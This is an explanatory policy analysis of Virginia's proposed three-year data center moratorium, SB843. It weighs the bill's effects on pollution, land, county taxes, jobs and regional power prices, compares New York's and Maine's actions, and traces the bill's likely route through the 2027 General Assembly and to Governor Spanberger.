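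Air permits show how much a site's generators may emit, but actual emissions depend on how often they run. Residents tend to worry about the permitted total across dozens of neighboring sites, which is reasonable for a long blackout, when many generators would run at once. Nobody can reliably estimate how much pollution a three-year halt would prevent until state agencies finish the generator review that Spanberger ordered.

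Power plants may affect air quality more than backup generators do. Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* describes a proposed 3,000 MW gas plant meant to supply data centers. The plant would run far more often than an emergency diesel generator. A halt would prevent power plant pollution only if it led Dominion to build less or run its plants less, so the benefit depends on the same contracts as the effect on bills.

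Land use is the easiest to measure, though the usual figure is for floor space. Loudoun County's data centers have 53 million square feet, which would cover about 1,200 acres if every building had one story and no grounds. The Digital Gateway plan would have put 27.6 million square feet on 2,100 acres. At that density, Loudoun's data centers would occupy about 4,000 acres, a little over 1 percent of the county. This rough estimate leaves out power lines and substations. It also understates the effect on other builders, who want the same sites near roads and utilities. W.Media reported that data centers have made it significantly harder to develop housing and other projects in Loudoun.

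Until at least 2030, a halt on approvals would keep data centers off farms and other land where none have been built. It would not help people who live beside existing data centers.

### Taxes and jobs

Loudoun County has far more to lose from a halt than Prince William County. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion connected to data centers in its 2027 budget, or about 40 percent of revenue. In Prince William, the share was 7 percent in fiscal 2023. Under SB843, both counties would keep the revenue from existing buildings.

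Loudoun's budget allows a very rough estimate of the future revenue from new data centers. The county has about half the state's industry, so its data centers probably drew between 2,500 and 3,300 MW when it wrote the budget. Dividing the $1.3 billion in revenue by that range gives $390,000 to $520,000 per megawatt, or about $40 million to $50 million a year for a 100 MW data center. Other counties have different tax rates, and the tax depends more on the value of the servers than on the power they use. Still, a rural county that expected one such building could lose enough revenue to matter greatly to its schools.

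Counties would first lose tax revenue from the halt in 2029, because a project approved in July 2027 would take about two years to finish its site plan and construction. A county would lose about three years of payments if the company waited and then built, and all of them if the company went elsewhere.

A halt would affect the state's budget less, because existing data centers can supply most of what the state may keep from its new electricity tax. It would save the state little on the sales tax exemption, which supporters sometimes count as savings, because a company that never buys the servers pays no sales tax on them either.

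Most of the 74,000 jobs that JLARC counted depend on construction, and builders would keep working on approved projects. Work would decline as those projects finished, probably starting in 2028 or 2029. A halt on connections could cause an earlier decline, because few companies would pay to finish a building that might have no power. Construction workers can move to other projects, but few other industries in Virginia are building on this scale, and electricians who specialize in data centers might have to leave the state.

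Permanent jobs are a small part of the loss. The 23 unbuilt data centers that Loudoun's supervisors debated in September would employ about 50 people each, or some 1,150 in total, roughly as many as a single building needs at the height of construction.

Developers could face some of the costs of a halt before it begins. The credit rating firm Morningstar DBRS warned in July that taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could weaken the credit quality of data center projects, Utility Dive reported. Lenders who think SB843 might pass have reason to charge more to finance a Virginia project, or to require approvals before they lend.

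### Whether building would move within PJM

Riley's warning about neighboring states concerned investment, but it also raises the most serious electricity-related objection to a halt. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A data center moved from Loudoun to Ohio or Pennsylvania would add the same demand to the same auction. Every zone in PJM, including Dominion's, paid $325 in the July auction. Virginians would still pay the higher capacity price, but the other state would collect the property tax.

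If a halt pushed a data center to another state within PJM, Virginians would avoid some costs. Dominion would need fewer local lines and substations, and perhaps fewer power plants. Virginia would also be less likely to face higher prices than the rest of the region, because PJM can charge more in a zone that cannot import enough power, and it models Dominion's territory separately for that purpose. The water use, land use and diesel exhaust would occur in the other state. Virginians would still face higher regional power prices, however, unless the project left PJM or was never built.

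It is hard to predict how many projects would move. Companies that train AI models can build almost anywhere with enough power, including Texas, most of which has a separate grid. Banks and cloud companies with customers in Northern Virginia have stronger reasons to stay and might wait. Long delays for power in Dominion's territory were already pushing some companies to look elsewhere. A three-year halt would add less than three years to those delays. For example, a project that could not get power until 2032 might lose little by waiting until 2030 for a site plan.

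At least one local halt has clearly driven a developer away. Oldham County, Kentucky, removed a clause from its halt that would have exempted applications already on file, and a company that had applied to build a 100 MW data center gave up on the county, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). But a developer can leave a county much more easily than it can leave Virginia, which has the world's largest data center market.

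Other states may not be as welcoming as the industry's warning implies. Troutman Pepper Locke lists Pennsylvania, Maryland and Michigan among the states where legislators introduced moratorium bills, and all three are at least partly in PJM. If several PJM states paused together, companies would have fewer places to build on the same grid, and capacity prices might ease. Virginia would run a greater risk of losing revenue, and have less effect on prices, if it paused alone.

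### New York's pause and Maine's veto

New York has the only statewide halt, and it is much narrower than SB843. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for large data centers while the state writes rules for the industry, according to the law firm Linklaters.

| | New York's order | SB843 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Governor's executive order | State law |
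| Approvals stopped | State environmental permits | Local approvals and state permits |
| Size | 50 MW or more | No minimum reported |
| Length | One year, to July 2027 | Three years, to July 2030 |
| Projects that already have permits | Exempt | No exemption reported |

The threshold applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, so a developer cannot avoid it by promising to use less than the building could draw. A developer could still design a 49 MW building. Quartz (2026) reported that the order does not apply to smaller facilities that serve hospitals and universities. Fortune (2026) reported that it exempts projects with permits. An exemption like this would remove most of the vested rights problem that SB843 faces.

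New York's legislature had wanted more. In June it passed a bill for a one-year halt with a 20 MW threshold, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill also called for environmental impact assessments, labor protections and new rates for data centers' power and water (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The Pause to Protect Coalition likewise wants Virginia to combine a pause with specific rules.

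New York's halt is too recent to resolve the dispute over what a halt does. In early December 2026 the order was less than five months old, and data centers take well over a year to build, so even a very effective pause would barely have affected power demand or tax revenue. The more useful early test will be whether the state finishes its rules by July 2027 or extends the halt.

Even then, the comparison with New York has limits. New York had few data centers when it acted (Izaguirre, 2026). Nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests were waiting to connect to its grid in May, about a fifth of what Dominion alone has in contracting. Its counties do not depend on the industry as Loudoun does. New York also has its own grid operator, so a project that moves from New York to Pennsylvania leaves the state's power market, while one that moves there from Virginia stays within PJM.

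Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local and regional support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*. SB843 also lacks an exemption for locally supported projects. The omission would matter much more in Virginia, which has far more projects in development, some of them backed by local governments.

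## The path through the January 2027 session

On November 10, 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democratic legislative leaders announced "Moving Virginia Forward," a joint agenda for the next session that includes several data center proposals but no moratorium. House Speaker Don Scott and Senate Majority Leader Scott Surovell both endorsed it, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger, General Assembly Leaders Preview Key Legislative Priorities* (2026). Senators Russet Perry and Danica Roem, the sponsors of SB843, will therefore need votes from colleagues whose leaders did not include a moratorium in the agenda.

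The data center proposals come mostly from the plan Spanberger announced in September. *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (Schmidt and Heckt, 2026) lists local approval for facilities above 25 MW, a ban on nondisclosure agreements with local officials, stronger oversight of cooling water, and a larger share of transmission costs for data center companies. *Spanberger, Democratic Leaders Preview 'Moving Virginia Forward' Agenda* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds a ban on localities approving data centers behind closed doors. According to *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation* (Giella, 2026), the nondisclosure ban would cover local staff, supervisors, planning commissions, and zoning boards.

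Schmidt and Heckt report that the 25 MW rule would require local approval "regardless of prior project approvals." If that phrase is meant literally, a company that had already won a rezoning might need another local vote before it could build, and it would probably claim a vested right to build without one. The phrase may only mean that by-right zoning would no longer be enough.

Legislators had not yet filed bills for the agenda when the leaders announced it, so its proposals had no patrons. Delegate Kathy Tran of Fairfax County, who chairs the House Democratic caucus, spoke for the nondisclosure ban at the event. Spanberger said she would announce more proposals in the following weeks.

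### HB1515 and the November deadline

Legislators can probably no longer pass HB1515, Delegate Irene Shin's moratorium bill from January 2026. The House Rules Committee carried it over in February, but committees had only until November 16 to act on bills left from the 2026 session, according to the Virginia General Assembly calendar. As of late August, FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026) listed no committee action since February, only a July entry moving the bill to the list for the new session. The bill can still pass only if the Rules Committee acted on it between then and the deadline.

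A committee can kill a carried-over bill by not acting on it, which is how Roem lost an earlier data center bill, SB284. That bill would have kept data centers at least a mile from national parks, state parks and other historic sites, and allowed them only where they would do little harm to farmland and cultural resources. The Senate carried it over from 2024, and BillTrack50's *SB284* (2024) lists its last action as "Left in General Laws and Technology" on November 19 of that year.

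Shin could refile her bill with a later end date. The same deadline applied to the other bills legislators had postponed, including SB339, which addressed whether other customers subsidize power for the largest users.

### From filing to a floor vote

The session opens on January 13, 2027. Sessions in odd-numbered years last 30 days, and legislators can extend them by up to 30 more, according to the *Legislative Schedule* of the Virginia Citizens Defense League, a gun-rights group. The 2025 session lasted 46 days. The dates marked "about" in this table assume the 2027 session follows the 2025 pattern.

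| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2026 | Prefiling begins: legislators may submit bills for the next session |
| January 13, 2027 | Prefiling ends at 10 a.m., and the session opens |
| About February 9 | Crossover: each chamber must finish its own bills |
| About February 27 | Adjournment |
| About April 7 | Legislators return for a short session on vetoes and the governor's amendments |
| July 1 | New laws normally take effect |

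Perry and Roem have already filed SB843. Other legislators can introduce moratorium bills after the session opens, but they will probably introduce few. In 2026, each member could introduce only five bills or resolutions after prefiling ended, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *Key Dates for 2026 General Assembly Session* (2026).

After a bill is filed, it goes to a committee, which may first send it to a subcommittee. The committee can approve the bill, rewrite it, reject it or ignore it. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and if it passes, the other chamber repeats the process. If the two chambers pass different versions, a small group of members from both negotiates a compromise, and each chamber votes again. That is how Roem's 2026 siting bill, SB94, lost its rule confining data centers to industrial land.

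SB843 would have about four weeks to get through the Senate, a short time for a bill that affects local zoning, state permits and power connections. Time was also a concern in October, when Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Chesterfield Republican, wanted to bring up a moratorium during a special session planned for October 26. Legislators were to meet for at least three days to elect judges, and Surovell said that schedule left no room for the committee hearings a moratorium would need, according to Heckt (2026), in *General Assembly calls off Oct. 26 special session to elect judges*. A House resolution also limited which bills members could introduce. Leaders then canceled the session because of scheduling conflicts.

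In 2026 the House could postpone HB1515 without rejecting it. Virginia allows committees to carry bills over only from an even-numbered year to the next odd-numbered one, so committees will not have that option in 2027. A committee that does not want to pass SB843 will have to defeat it or leave it without a vote. Not voting would be easier for members who do not want voters to know their position.

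### The committees likely to hear SB843

The Senate Committee on Local Government is the most likely to hear the bill first. It took up SB94 in 2026 and also proposed a new version of the House siting bill, as the text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 153* (2026) shows. VA AWWA's *SB 94 (Roem)*, a bill summary from Virginia's association of water professionals, gives the votes on SB94 before the House changed it:

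- Local Government: 8 to 5, with one abstention
- Finance and Appropriations: 10 to 5
- Full Senate: 21 to 18, with one abstention

SB94 passed the Senate with 21 votes and would have failed if two of those senators had voted no. It limited where companies could build data centers, while SB843 would stop approvals statewide for three years, so Perry and Roem probably can't count on all 21 votes. They may gain some Republicans, since Sturtevant also wants a moratorium and opinion has shifted since the winter. Because SB843 also restricts the SCC, it could involve the Commerce and Labor Committee, which usually handles utility bills.

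The Finance and Appropriations Committee may also have to approve SB843, as it did SB94. Senator Louise Lucas, who led the committee's budget work in 2026, said that summer that a moratorium deserved serious consideration. A federal grand jury indicted her on corruption charges in October, and she did not attend the November announcement. She keeps her vote unless she leaves office, but the case could weaken the influence of one of the few senior Democrats who have shown interest in a moratorium.

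In the House, the Speaker assigns bills to committees. HB1515 went to the Rules Committee and then to its Studies Subcommittee, while SB94 went to Counties, Cities and Towns. Speaker Scott's choice of committee could therefore matter almost as much as his vote. He opposed ending the sales tax exemption in 2026 because of the effect on union construction jobs, and a three-year halt on approvals would raise the same concern. He has also endorsed stricter rules for the industry, which he could offer his members as an alternative to a moratorium.

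### The votes needed to pass a bill or override a veto

Democrats won 64 of the 100 House seats in November 2025 and 21 of the 40 Senate seats in 2023, the last time the whole Senate was on the ballot. The table lists the number of votes needed if every member votes.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats Democrats won | 64 | 21 |
| Votes to pass an ordinary bill | 51 | 21 |
| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 27 |
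| Votes to make a law take effect before July 1 | 80 | 32 |

Lieutenant Governor Ghazala Hashmi, a Democrat, can break most ties in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members present in each chamber, and those votes must also be a majority of all its members. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Spanberger veto, they would need three Republicans in the House and six in the Senate. Each Democrat who sided with her would raise the number of Republicans needed in that chamber by one.

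The last row matters to residents who want an immediate pause, because a law can take effect before July only if the legislature declares an emergency and four fifths of the members voting in each chamber agree. Supporters would need at least 16 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, which seems out of reach.

Some data center bills have won two thirds of the vote in both chambers. The compromise on siting passed the House with 91 votes, and VPAP's *HB153* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 29 to 10. Because the Senate has only 21 Democrats, at least eight Republicans must have supported it. But that bill required little more than a noise study. Roem's stricter version is a better guide to how senators might vote on a moratorium, and it won 54 percent of the votes cast in the Senate, well short of two thirds.

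### What Spanberger could do with the bill

If both chambers pass SB843, Spanberger can sign it, veto it, return it with amendments, or let it become law without her signature. She has seven days to act on a bill that reaches her with at least seven days left in the session. For bills that arrive later, including many of the most disputed ones, she has until 30 days after adjournment, about March 29.

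If Spanberger vetoes the bill before legislators return in April, they can try to override her then. If she proposes amendments instead, each chamber can accept them by majority vote. Enacting the original bill over her objection takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If legislators reject the amendments but don't reach two thirds for the original bill, it goes back to her, and she has another 30 days to sign or veto it.

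A veto at that point is final, because the legislature has finished its work. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the siting bill at this stage in 2025, according to McGuireWoods. Spanberger could veto SB843 then too, even if some Republicans supported it.

She could also propose amendments instead of signing or vetoing the bill. She could shorten the halt to a year, exempt projects that already have a rezoning, or tie the end date to the rules her agencies are writing. She could also copy Youngkin's reenactment clause, which would delay the law until the 2028 legislature passed it again. Some of these changes would make the moratorium easier to defend in court, but supporters who want a three-year halt might see little value in what remained.

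Spanberger's public statements suggest that she would resist SB843 as filed. She opposed bans in July, and her agenda relies on local officials to decide which large projects go ahead. Youngkin objected to the 2025 bill as "a one-size-fits-all approach" (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*). That objection would apply more strongly to SB843, which would prevent a county from approving a data center it wanted. Spanberger could accept a short, narrow halt without contradicting her July statement, which was about bans.

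### The November 2027 elections

All 140 seats in the legislature will be on the ballot in November 2027. Members will vote on SB843 in the winter, and the halt would begin on July 1, four months before the election. Incumbents would therefore have to defend their position on the moratorium when voters had seen almost none of its effects.

Data center critics won local elections in Chesapeake and Prince William, which gives incumbents some reason to support limits. But those candidates ran in places where a particular project or site was in dispute. A delegate whose district has no large proposals may hear more about electric bills or construction jobs than about where the next data center will go.

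Perry represents part of Loudoun County, and her seat is on the ballot too. She presumably thinks her voters will accept some risk to the county's data center revenue.

The leaders' agenda lets cautious Democrats vote instead to end secrecy agreements and by-right approval for large projects, then tell voters that they acted on data centers without stopping the industry. This may be the largest political obstacle to SB843, because the bill's supporters would have to explain why those measures are not enough. The Pause to Protect Coalition answers that companies can keep winning approvals while the state writes its rules, but that argument supports a halt only until the rules are ready.

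Democrats also have a narrow majority in the Senate, which would end if they lost two of the 21 seats they won in 2023. Spanberger does not face the same electoral risk, since Virginia governors cannot serve consecutive terms. Her term ends in January 2030, so her successor would be in office when SB843's moratorium expired.

### Bills in Congress

Virginia's members of Congress have also joined the debate. *Virginia's federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers* (Heckt, 2026) reports that US Senator Mark Warner and US Representative Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, had introduced bills on the data center industry by mid-September. That month, Subramanyam, whose district includes Loudoun, told the Brookings Institution in an interview that he had warned the industry that a national moratorium would win if "we do nothing." lowkell (2026) posted the video in *Rep. Suhas Subramanyam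 (D-VA10) Says He's Warned the Data Center Industry*. Like Spanberger, he seems to regard new rules as a way to prevent a moratorium.

Giella also describes a recently introduced Data Center Oversight Act but does not say whether it is before Congress or the General Assembly. The act would require operators to disclose who owns a data center, how much water and energy it uses, and which costs might be passed on to other utility customers. Operators that fail to comply could be fined up to $1 million a day. The act would be compatible with a moratorium because a state can require disclosure from existing data centers while it stops approving new ones.

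A national moratorium had little support in Congress over the summer. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported on July 1, in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on data center energy legislation and that no moratorium was under consideration.

Congress could pass a law that overrides state moratoriums, but it would probably have to do so explicitly, because states traditionally control land use and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to take it over. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to propose a federal law overriding many state AI laws. The order excluded state laws on data center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. The exclusion could protect a halt on local approvals, though a permitting reform might still limit DEQ's ability to refuse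 permits. SB843's restrictions on power connections face a greater risk of conflict with federal law, because federal regulators oversee interstate transmission.
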